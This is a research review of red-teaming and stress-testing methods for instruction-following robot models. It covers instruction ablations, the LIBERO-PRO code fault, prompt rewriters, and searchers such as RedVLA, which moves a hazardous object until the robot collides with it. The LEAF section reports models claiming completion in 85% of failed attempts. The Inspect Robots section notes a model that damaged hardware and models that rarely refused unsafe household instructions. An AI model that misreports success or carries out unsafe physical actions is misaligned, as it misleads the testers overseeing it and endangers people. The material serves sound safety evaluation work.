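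Fei and colleagues' conclusion that models tend to ignore instructions completely fits the Object suite but is too strong as a general claim. OpenVLA lost 50 points under rewritten instructions and π0 lost 33, which couldn't happen if the words had no effect. They also report that blank instructions substantially reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success only on the Long suite. This is hard to reconcile with the Goal suite, where ten tasks share a scene and a robot without instructions can only guess. Xie and Alanwar found that OpenVLA-OFT, given gibberish or an empty string in such a scene, completed the intended task only 10–13% of the time. It carried out one default task, such as turning on the stove, and succeeded when that was the right one.

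In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx", and the robot made nearly the same movements. They also found that paraphrases barely affected success, and attributed this to memorisation.

A fault in the benchmark's published code makes some of these results unreliable. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, explain that the program stored each new instruction inside a task file but read the robot's command from the file's name, which still contained the original wording. In the paraphrase test, the robot therefore never received the paraphrase. In the test with a changed task, it received the old command while the success check scored the new task, so a robot that obeyed its command would have failed. The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged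 the fault. It is unclear whether the fault affected the nonsense example, which would look the same if the nonsense had never reached the robot.

Other work supports the basic finding on the Object suite. Zhan and colleagues replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something" and tested π0 combined with their method for strengthening its use of language. The model succeeded 96.2% of the time on Object and 5.4% on Goal, where the task can't be inferred from the scene alone.

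### Instructions that call up memorised movements

A robot can also use an instruction without understanding it. Chen and colleagues corrected the fault, then tested π0.5 by changing the object, verb or destination in a command, or by moving objects in the scene. Of 381 rollouts, 52% repeated the original task and 15% carried out a different task from the training data. In 27%, the robot did what the changed situation required or came close, and 4% were incoherent. A second person labelled 117 rollouts and agreed 91% of the time on whether the robot had fallen back on a familiar behaviour.

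When Chen and colleagues changed several parts of a Goal command at once, the robot performed another familiar task in 21 of 30 rollouts, which shows that the words had an effect. On the Spatial suite, the robot put the bowl in its usual place in all 30 rollouts, although the command named a new destination.

They describe this with an idealised model in which the robot looks up the nearest instruction it knows:

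k(x) = the training instruction j that minimises d( f(x), f(xⱼ) ).

Here f turns an instruction into a list of numbers, and d measures the distance between two lists. The robot then performs the movements it learned for instruction k(x), using its cameras to adjust them. When the target object was moved 10 cm, π0.5 usually followed it. When another object took the target's usual place and was also shifted 10 cm, the robot reached for the wrong object in all nine rollouts and tracked it accurately.

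Measurements of π0.5's internal state are consistent with this explanation. Chen and colleagues took 45 rollouts in which the model had switched to another familiar task and compared its internal state with the states that the ten standard commands produce in the same scene. In 34 of them, the closest match was the task the robot actually performed. Comparing the words alone identified that task in only 22. In a separate test, they replaced the internal state throughout a rollout with one from another task. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 rollouts, and in none of 200 without the replacement. The robot never completed the other task, so the internal state influences which movement it makes but is not enough to complete the task.

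The lookup model also suggests that a wording attacker is searching for a command that still asks for the original task but lies closer to a different training instruction. Chen and colleagues consider paraphrases that leave the lookup unchanged and new tasks that may or may not change it, but not paraphrases that change it. If "switch on the hot plate" fails for this reason, the robot should competently perform a different task, such as moving a plate. Scoring failed rollouts against the other tasks' goals, as suggested for SABER, would show whether this happens. Xie and Alanwar used such checks to identify OpenVLA-OFT's default tasks.

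### Control tests for an attacker study

An attacker's results are much easier to interpret if the robot is also tested on three controls: an empty instruction, a nonsense instruction, and an instruction for a different task in the same scene.

The empty instruction measures how much the words contribute. If S(c) is the success rate on the original task under command c, the contribution is

D = S(original) − S(empty).

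When D is near zero, the robot doesn't need the instruction. Averages over many tasks can hide this. Suppose a robot needs the instruction on only two tasks out of ten, and an attacker makes it fail every time on those two. The robot looks fairly robust because its overall failure rate is only 20%, but the attacker has succeeded on every task where it could.

D is a guide to the damage, but the actual damage can be greater. A misleading command can do more harm than an empty one by triggering the wrong movement.

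These figures for π0.5 show how the controls change the interpretation. The blank-instruction results come from Zhan and colleagues and the others from Chen and colleagues, who used the corrected code, so small differences between the rows mean little:

| Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.4% | 98.6% | 96.4% | 91.8% |
| Paraphrase from LIBERO-PRO | 98.0% | 99.0% | 94.6% | 90.8% |
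| Blank | 65% | 52% | 11% | 72% |
| Different task, scored on the new goal | 53.0% | 11.0% | 21.2% | 17.0% |

Paraphrasing the instruction barely changes π0.5's success rate on any suite, but only the Goal result is strong evidence that the model can handle paraphrases. On Goal, it succeeds 94.6% of the time with the paraphrase and 11% with no instruction, so it must be getting the task from the paraphrase. On Long, its 90.8% success rate with the paraphrase is much weaker evidence, because it succeeds 72% of the time with no instruction. The Goal result also covers only these paraphrases, and LIBERO-Para's are much harder for many models.

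Testing a robot with an empty instruction and with nonsense about as long as the real instruction helps show whether it fails because information is missing or because the text is strange. If the robot succeeds with both, it doesn't need the instruction. If it succeeds with the empty instruction but fails with nonsense, the unfamiliar text is disturbing its movements. An attacker's long, odd commands might then work for the same reason, and the failures would be little evidence that particular words matter.

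The different-task instruction shows whether the robot can act on what it is told. Evaluators should score each rollout against the new task, the original task and any other familiar tasks in the scene. Completing the new task shows that the robot followed the instruction. Completing the original suggests that it relied on the scene, and completing a third suggests that the wording triggered the wrong memorized task. The new task must also be possible. Chen and colleagues checked this for the Object suite with a scripted program that was given every object's position. It succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 11% for π0.5.

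A success rate alone can leave out some of what a robot does when its instruction is empty. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested six robot models on LIBERO-Goal from fixed starting states. With an empty instruction, every model started moving in every episode, and five often completed a task no one had asked for. Two versions of GR00T used the instruction to choose a task but not to decide whether to move, and they moved even when the request was impossible. Fine-tuning one model to hold still when given no task stopped it from completing tasks in that situation but did not reliably keep it still.

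The controls have to be repeated for each target. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports that models trained on the same data differed considerably in how much they relied on the scene instead of the words, and that neither the size of the underlying language model nor general performance predicted this. A study should also record the exact text that reaches the robot, because with the LIBERO-PRO fault, an attacker could train against a robot that never received the attacker's instructions.

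For ten tasks, the three controls take 1,500 rollouts, or 50 per control per task. Running them before training would also show where an attacker is likely to learn something.

### Searching for wordings that work

The same methods can also find commands that help a robot succeed. These commands are a useful check on an attack, because a wording that works reliably shows that the robot has the skill it needs.

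Watts and Cui tried to turn such findings into general advice. They collected 5,453 pairs of tasks and wordings, each with a score, and asked Claude to derive 10 to 20 rules from them. One rule is to keep "plate" and never say "dish", and another is to change "onto" to "on". At deployment, a language model rewrites each command once according to the rules before it goes to π0. For tasks they could not simulate, they based the score on how closely the robot's predicted gripper movements matched a recording. This score correlated only moderately (0.54) with actual success.

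The relative gain of 16–27% on 12 new tasks was only about 4 to 6.5 percentage points, because π0 started from 23–26%. Under convoluted commands, for example, it rose from 24.5% to about 31%. That is still below the 36.1% it achieved with the benchmark's own commands, though the 36.1% is based on only one command per task.

Some of the gain came from rewriting alone, without the rules. A language model given only a generic instruction to rephrase raised success on machine-written everyday requests from 26.0% to 28.8%, and adding the rules raised it by a further 5–7% in relative terms. On convoluted commands, generic rewriting didn't help, and all of the gain came from the rules.

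The study also collected requests from people aged 11 to 85, who watched a video of each task and asked a child, an adult or a robot to do it. π0 succeeded on 23.0% of these requests, slightly less often than on the deliberately convoluted commands and about as often as on instructions from an untrained attacker.

*VLA Grounder* (Shodiev, Kachaev and colleagues, 2026) trained the rewriter with GRPO. A language model sees the scene and the user's instruction, writes a command, and earns a reward when the frozen robot model succeeds, which is nearly the opposite of the set-up for a reward-trained attacker. The prompt encourages short commands that mention colour, shape and position, so "champagne glass" might become "tall white glass".

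They also tested the same language model without reinforcement learning, a comparison missing from the SABER study. These are averages over seven groups of tasks that involve symbols, colours and signs:

| Rewriter | π0 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 24.4% |
| Detailed prompt, no training | 20.8% | 34.6% |
| Training, generic prompt | 37.3% | 47.3% |
| Training and detailed prompt | 40.0% | 63.9% |

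Training accounted for 19 of the 22 points gained on π0. GEPA, a search method that improves prompts without training the model that writes them, reached 55.2% with OpenVLA, so most, but not all, of the improvement was possible without reinforcement learning.

On two other groups of tasks, the rewriters also worked with robot models they weren't trained with. One trained with π0 raised OpenVLA's success rate from 57.0% to 62.0%, close to the 64.0% from a rewriter trained with OpenVLA. In a test on a physical arm with a third robot model, the gripper got above the right object in 38 of 50 trials, up from 26. The test didn't measure whether the gripper picked the object up.

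Rewarding success also makes invalid commands less of a problem. A command that names the wrong object usually fails the original success check, so training discourages the rewriter from producing it. An automatic audit found that 98.9% of 6,416 rewrites kept the same object and destination. The judge was the untrained version of the rewriter, so it may have shared some of the rewriter's mistakes. The audit also didn't cover the symbol tasks, where the rewrites changed the most.

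*Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning* (Bhatia, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) presents SARL, a method that can change the command during a rollout. A language model proposes candidate commands, and SARL learns a value Q(s, c) for giving command c in situation s, based on whether the task eventually succeeds. It then chooses commands with probability proportional to exp(Q). One robot grabbed a spoon whenever a command mentioned the hammer, so SARL learned to use directions such as "move right" instead.

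On long tasks, SARL raised success from near zero to as much as 80% within 60 to 100 attempts. It improved success on five of ten simulated tasks and on all four tasks with a physical arm, where each success rate is based on ten trials. A language model that adjusted its commands based on past attempts, without reinforcement learning, did much worse because many sensible commands had unexpected effects on the robot.

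### What rewriting can't repair

Rewriting works best when the robot has the skill but doesn't connect it with the user's words. Shodiev and colleagues found the largest gains on symbols, where the rewriter could replace "sunrise icon" with "white card with yellow sun". The language model identifies the symbol, so the robot only has to find a white card. On tasks that already named a colour, π0 didn't improve (45.3% before and 44.8% after). Gains were also small when several similar objects were on the table, because the robot still made visual and physical mistakes.

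Rewriting instructions also has little effect on a robot that makes little use of language. Watts and Cui repeated their experiment on π0.5. On tasks in its fine-tuning set, they raised success from 93.6% to 97.8%, mostly by replacing words such as "hot plate" and "dish". On other tasks, the rules made no measurable difference. Bhatia and colleagues likewise say that SARL requires a robot that responds differently to different commands, and four of their simulated tasks remained unsolved.

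The weakness remains in the robot, so a word that the rules don't cover can still cause a failure. A developer who deploys a rewriter should therefore test it together with the robot, by passing the attacker's commands through the rewriter first. The rewriter may remove many old failures, but it can also introduce new ones by misreading the scene.

Correcting a model that has memorised movements requires different training data. Chen and colleagues trained a physical arm on 400 demonstrations, either all in one layout or spread over four layouts in which the same command required different movements. With objects in new positions, the arm trained in one layout succeeded 3 times in 40, and the arm trained in four succeeded 30 times in 40. Success rose to 35 in 40 when each training step also paired demonstrations from different layouts. The arm trained in one layout succeeded 19 times in 20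 when the instruction was simply paraphrased, so a test of wording alone would not have revealed the problem.

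## Automated red teaming that changes the scene

A robot that has memorised its movements can pass a test that varies only the wording of instructions and still fail once the objects move, so some searches for failures change the scene instead. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve places where an attacker can first interfere with a robot, including the user's instruction and the physical surroundings.

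Searches for conditions that cause failures predate robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) searched simulated encounters between aircraft for near-collisions that a collision-avoidance system fails to prevent. *RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) trained a system to search for conditions in which robot arms fail. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used a system called RoboART to forecast failures by editing photographs. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed hazardous objects in a robot's path. In *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play*, which presents a system called RALLY, one language model looks for weaknesses in a robot program that another has written.

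| System | What it varies | What scores a trial | Trained searcher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABER | Wording | Task failure, minus a penalty for large edits | Yes |
| Q-DIG | Wording | How close the success rate is to 50% | No |
| Adaptive stress testing | Disturbances at each step | Failure, and how likely the disturbances are | Depends on the algorithm |
| RoboMD | Colours, lighting, objects | Outcome of the most similar recorded rollout | Yes |
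| RoboART | Photographs of the scene | Distance from familiar photographs | No |
| RedVLA | Position of one added object | An unsafe event | No |
| RALLY | Object positions, camera views and similar | Failure that a later repair fixes | No |

### RedVLA: one object in the robot's way

RedVLA keeps the instruction and adds one object to a LIBERO scene, such as a bottle that the arm could knock over. Zhang and colleagues first record the robot doing the task normally. They mark where the gripper travels, where it closes and where it repeatedly moves up and down, and put the object in one of these regions. With a stand-in VLA they confirm that the unsafe event can occur, and they also check that the task is still possible. The search then adjusts the position for each target:

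1. The target attempts the task. If the unsafe event occurs, the search ends.
2. Otherwise, the program finds x*, the point on the gripper's path closest to the object. For events that involve grasping, it uses the closest point at which the gripper shut.
3. The object moves 1 cm across the table towards that point, from p to p + α (x* − p) / |x* − p|, where α is the step size. If the new position would make objects overlap, the program halves the step.
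4. The target tries again, for up to ten rounds.

The search needs only the gripper's path, so it is black-box. Each unsuccessful round also shows which way to move the object, whereas an attacker that changes instructions gets no such guidance from a harmless command.

Small programs read the simulator's state to detect unsafe behavior. Of the 135 scenes, 99 test for a single event, such as a collision with a bottle; 22 for a repeated event, such as knocking a bowl more than three times; and 14 for a sequence, such as turning on the stove and then putting a book on it. The original task has its own success check, so a robot can complete the task and still count as unsafe.

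| Target | Search found an unsafe event | Task completed in the altered scene | Unsafe event when the discovered scene is replayed once |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.9% | 39.1% | 45.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.5% | 44.7% | 70.5% |
| VLA-Adapter | 89.9% | 48.4% | 64.3% |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 91.6% | 45.3% | 69.5% |
| π0 | 93.2% | 54.6% | 57.8% |
| π0.5 | 95.5% | 62.1% | 59.3% |

The last column gives the better estimate of how dangerous a discovered scene is. A search counts as successful if any of its rounds produced the event, so some of those events were luck. The same is true of wordings that an attacker selects after one rollout. The starting positions alone produced the event in 39–57% of single attempts. In 49–83% of cases, they produced it at least once in five attempts. Moving the object raised the single-attempt rate by about 10 percentage points on average.

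Zhang and colleagues observe that more capable robots are more often unsafe. OpenVLA, the weakest, has by far the lowest unsafe rate, mostly because of the sequences, where its rate was 23–28% and π0.5's was 90–98%. A robot that can't turn on the stove can't complete the unsafe sequence of turning it on and then putting a book on it. The published averages also give the 14 sequence scenes 40% of the weight. If every scene counts equally, the unsafe rates are about 87% for OpenVLA and 96% for π0.5, so the weaker robot is not much better at avoiding bottles.

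One test compares the effect of changing the instruction with that of changing the scene. In the original scenes, blank, garbled, reversed or unrelated instructions led to unsafe events in about 5% of rollouts, against 0.5% with the normal instruction. When the hazardous object was added, the rate was 93% under the normal instruction and 82% under a blank one. The comparison is uneven because the original scenes didn't contain that object for the robot to hit, but it does show that many of these collisions have little to do with language.

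In tests on a physical arm, Zhang and colleagues laid a knife on the target object or stood cups along the arm's path, and π0 and π0.5 grasped the knife or knocked over cups in more than 80% of trials. They also trained a small network to estimate risk from π0's internal features and stop the arm when the estimated risk is high. It reduced unsafe events from 91% to 31% on familiar tasks and from 98% to 47% on new ones, but lowered success in ordinary scenes by 4 and 10 points. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RedVLA can find only the hazards that people have put on its list.

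### Adaptive stress testing: failures that are also likely

RedVLA's score does not account for how likely a scene is, such as a knife balanced on a bowl, which few people would leave that way. Lee and colleagues had good reason to include likelihood in their score, because almost any system fails if conditions are bad enough. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment. They therefore look for the most likely way to reach a failure.

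At each time step, the searcher chooses a disturbance x, such as a gust of wind. A probability model, based on data or expert knowledge, gives p(x | s), the likelihood of that disturbance in the current state s. The reward is

- R_E, if the run ends in a failure
- −d, if the run ends without one
- log p(x | s), at every other step

where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), R_E is usually 0. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among all the runs that fail, the most probable one earns the highest total.

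Suppose a robot is carrying a bowl to a plate while someone keeps bumping the table. One hard bump with a probability of 1 in 10,000 makes the robot miss the plate, and so do three light bumps with a probability of 1 in 10 each. Counting only those steps, the hard bump earns −9.2 and the light bumps earn −6.9 in total, so the search favours the light bumps. The miss distance d needs careful scaling, however. If d is in centimetres, a run that comes within 5 cm of failure without failing earns −5, which is more than either failure earns. Lee and colleagues note that the gap between R_E and −d has to be large enough to rank failures first.

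The miss distance gives the searcher partial credit for getting close to a failure, which a yes-or-no success check can't do. The standard reward treats all failures as equally bad, so the flight-management version adds a term for severity.

Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible disturbance sequences and spends most of its time on the promising branches. The search starts over for each problem. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) lists deep reinforcement learning, which trains a network, among the later alternatives. Both methods can treat the simulator as a black box. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the simulator only has to return the likelihood of each disturbance and whether a failure has occurred.

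Another version runs a new system and an old one in parallel and looks for likely conditions in which only the new one fails. Lee and colleagues used it to compare a prototype collision-avoidance system with its predecessor. It could also find failures that fine-tuning has introduced into a robot.

Instruction attackers have no equivalent of p(x | s). The KL penalty comes closest, because it favours text that the starting language model would often write. But that is the probability of a sentence from a language model prompted for rewordings, which may be very different from what people say to robots. If u(c) were the probability that a user says command c, the reward could be

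F(c) + η log u(c),

where F(c) is the failure rate and η sets the weight of likelihood. Imagine that one user in 50 says "switch on the hot plate", which fails 98% of the time, and one in a million says some 29-word version that always fails. With η = 0.1, the short command earns 0.59 and the long one −0.38. An attacker rewarded only for failure would choose the long one.

Estimating u(c) is difficult. Every long sentence is rare, even if long-winded requests are common as a group, so a fair measure would have to pool similar wordings. The requests that Watts and Cui collected from people would be a reasonable start. Finding the single most likely failure also doesn't show how often users encounter failures, which depends on the sum of u(c) F(c) over all commands.

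### RoboMD: a searcher trained on recorded rollouts

RoboMD applies reinforcement learning to the scenes robot arms work in. Sagar and colleagues first run the robot under known changes, such as a different table colour or dimmer light, and label each rollout as a success or a failure. They then train a network to turn an image and a short description into 512 numbers, so that rollouts with the same outcome lie close together and those with different outcomes lie far apart.

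The searcher moves through this space of numbers. It proposes a point, and the program looks up the nearest recorded rollout. If that rollout failed, the reward is

K / (1 + D) − 5N,

and if it succeeded, the reward is

−K′ / (H (1 + D)).

K and K′ are constants, D grows with the distance from the recorded rollouts, N counts how often the searcher has just repeated itself, and H is the length of the search. The searcher learns with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO.

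Training needs no new rollouts, which solves the main resource problem for robot attackers. But all outcomes come from the recordings, so the searcher can only extend patterns already in them. D also has an odd effect in the second formula, where moving further from the data reduces the penalty for a success. The reward also doesn't account for how often a black table or green lighting occurs in real kitchens.

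Sagar and colleagues tested RoboMD on 500 pairs of conditions, each pairing one that had led to success with one that had led to failure, and checked whether it ranked the failure as riskier. It was right 81% of the time on average over three tasks. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models of 2024, averaged about 44%, which is worse than chance. On 21 changes that were not in the training data, RoboMD's accuracy ranged from 61% to 80% across four simulated tasks. The main comparison omits an obvious baseline, the network's own prediction of success or failure without a searcher. That network had already learned to separate the two outcomes, so it is unclear how much the reinforcement learning added.

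Fine-tuning a cube-lifting robot on the failures that RoboMD ranked highest raised its accuracy from 68% to 93%. Fine-tuning on all the known failures raised it to only 85%, despite using about seven times as much data.

### Forecasting failures from edited photographs

In RoboART, Majumdar and colleagues wanted to predict how a physical robot would perform in new conditions without setting them up. People choose the conditions, so the method doesn't search for them. An image-editing model changes photographs from the start of ordinary attempts, for example by turning the table blue or adding a person beside it. It makes four versions of each photograph, and a vision-language model picks the most accurate or rejects them all.

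The program then passes each edited photograph through the robot's own network and measures how far the internal representation is from those of familiar photographs. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the program flags the photograph as an anomaly. The forecast is

predicted success rate = 1 − share of photographs flagged.

The threshold is set so that the share of ordinary photographs exceeding it equals the robot's normal failure rate. For a robot that normally succeeds 65% of the time, that share is 35%. If 90 of 100 photographs with a blue table exceed the threshold, the predicted success rate with the blue table is 10%.

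To check the forecasts, Majumdar and colleagues ran more than 500 trials with a physical arm, covering two robot models and twelve conditions. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 points for one model and 19 for the other. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect match. They describe 19 points as roughly the noise to expect from about 20 trials per condition. That seems too high, since even perfect forecasts would miss the measured rates by no more than about 9 points on average, so only the 10-point result is close to the best this test could show.

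RoboART correctly ranked two conditions whose effects were surprising. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one model's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing close by made almost no difference. Using real photographs of the changed conditions did not reduce the average error (20 and 21 points), although only about 20 photographs were available per condition. These errors may come from the assumption that an unfamiliar image means a failure. The method also misses anything a camera can't see, such as a heavier object.

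Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where they forecast the worst performance. After fine-tuning, the robot's success rate was two to seven times as high in those conditions and two to five times as high under other lighting and table colours. They did not train a robot on three randomly chosen conditions for comparison, so it is unknown how much choosing the conditions by forecast helped.

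### Reading the robot's program

In RALLY, published in November 2026, an ordinary computer program controls the robot, rather than a neural network. A language model called Bob writes the program, which calls tools for locating objects and moving the arm. A second language model, Alice, reads the program and the logs of its runs to look for a weakness. For instance, if the program locates objects only at the start, Alice can make an object move halfway through the run.

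Alice builds several such scenes without changing the task's goal, runs the program in each, and gives Bob one in which it fails. Bob has two attempts to repair the program. The repaired program replaces the old one only if it does better in the new scene and no worse in any earlier one. After eight cycles, the program is final.

Alice's score for a scene is

U = (1 − s₀) × max(0, s₁ − s₀),

where s₀ is the program's success rate before the repair and s₁ its success rate two cycles later. A scene that goes from 0% to 80% scores 0.8, one that goes from 50% to 100% scores 0.25, and an impossible scene scores nothing. Unlike Q-DIG's score, this one can reward a scene in which the robot always fails at first. It also removes the conflict in DR-Attacker's zero-sum game, since Alice gains only if Bob improves. On the other hand, a genuine failure that Bob can't repair scores the same as an impossible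 scene. The scores go into Alice's next prompt, and no model's weights change.

The tests used altered LIBERO scenes that neither model had seen. These are averages for 12 tasks:

| Source of Bob's extra practice scenes | Success in unseen altered scenes |
|---|---|
| None | 67.1% |
| Random changes | 66.8% |
| Random changes with about 50% success | 65.8% |
| Alice, with logs but not the program | 69.6% |
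| Alice, with logs and the program | 81.8% |

Nearly all the gain depends on reading the program. The third row shows the p(1 − p) rule of Rutherford and colleagues, which here did no better than giving Bob no extra scenes. Across all 40 tasks, Alice raised the success of four versions of Bob by 14 to 20 points.

The improvement also carried over to a physical arm. A program that Bob refined alone put a can in a box in 8 of 20 trials, and never when something hid the can from the main camera or when the box moved. After the cycles with Alice, the program succeeded in all 20 trials of the basic task, 14 of 20 with the can hidden, and all 20 with the box moved. A VLA has no lines of code to read, so this method can't be applied to it directly.

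### LEAF: hidden traps for robots run by language models

General-purpose language models can also control a robot directly, by looking at camera images and issuing movement commands. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF*, built 40 tasks to test whether such models notice and correct their own failures. Each task has a hidden trap that defeats the obvious approach. The levels refer to different kinds of trap, not to degrees of difficulty:

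| Level | What it changes | Example | GPT-6 Astra, first attempt | Claude Opus 5.5, first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | How the arm responds to commands | The gripper always stops slightly to one side | 88.9% | 100% |
| L2 | The state of the scene during the task | Lifting the ketchup knocks another item off the tray | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| L3 | Whether the obvious method can work | A card is too thin to pick up until it sticks out over an edge | 91.7% | 75.0% |
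| L4 | How well appearance matches shape | A transparent lid covers an apparently open box | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| L5 | Hidden weight, friction or stiffness | A bar is heavier at one end and tips when lifted in the middle | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Over all 40 tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 50.0% of the time on the first attempt and 86.7% within three attempts, compared with 47.5% and 82.5% for Opus 5.5. On the six longer tasks, which chain several traps together, the two models succeeded on 22–28% of first attempts. A version of π0.5 fine-tuned on successful recordings solved 2 of 31 test scenes on its first attempt.

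People designed LEAF's traps in advance, and no searcher adapts them to the robot. But LEAF has a stronger validity check than any of the instruction attackers. For every scene, Xie and colleagues wrote one program that uses information about the trap and completes the task, and another that lacks this information and fails. This confirms that the task is always possible and that the trap is a real obstacle.

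The leading models mostly struggled to work out what had gone wrong. After the models failed L4 and L5 tasks, Xie and colleagues restarted them with different amounts of information. Opus 5.5 succeeded 43% of the time when told only that the last attempt had failed, and 93% of the time when told the hidden cause. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 29% and 71%. Each figure is based on about 30 runs, but the gaps are large.

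The models were also bad at detecting whether they had succeeded. On two tasks with transparent parts, they reported completion in 85% of failed attempts. In one of these attempts, Opus 5.5 detected that the gripper had stopped early, but misinterpreted this as reaching the bottom of the box and left the cubes on the lid. A tester therefore needs to check success independently of the model's report.

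### Inspect Robots: shared parts for physical tests

Much of the testing software in each of these studies was written for that study. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source framework with standard interfaces, so researchers can reuse the parts. A task specifies the scene, the instruction, the time limit, the number of trials and one or more scoring rules. An adapter gives a language model camera images and tools for moving the robot, including a tool for declining the task. The robot has a separate interface, so the same task can run on different hardware.

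Two other parts would be especially useful for red teaming. Guards check each movement before the robot makes it, and can limit it or end the trial. That matters when researchers are trying to make a physical robot fail, and Leet and colleagues mention an earlier evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra damaged the hardware. The framework also records each trial's configuration, everything the robot model received and every movement it returned. This should make it easier to catch faults like the one in LIBERO-PRO, where the new instructions never reached the robot. Inspect Robots doesn't include a searcher, so researchers would have to connect their own.

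Leet and colleagues demonstrated the framework on a two-armed robot, with 20 trials per task. Setting up each of two small benchmarks and running the first model on it took less than two days, and each further model took three to eight hours. The safety benchmark tested six language models on four unsafe household instructions. Four models refused one of the instructions in most trials, but no model refused any of the other three more than once in 20 trials.
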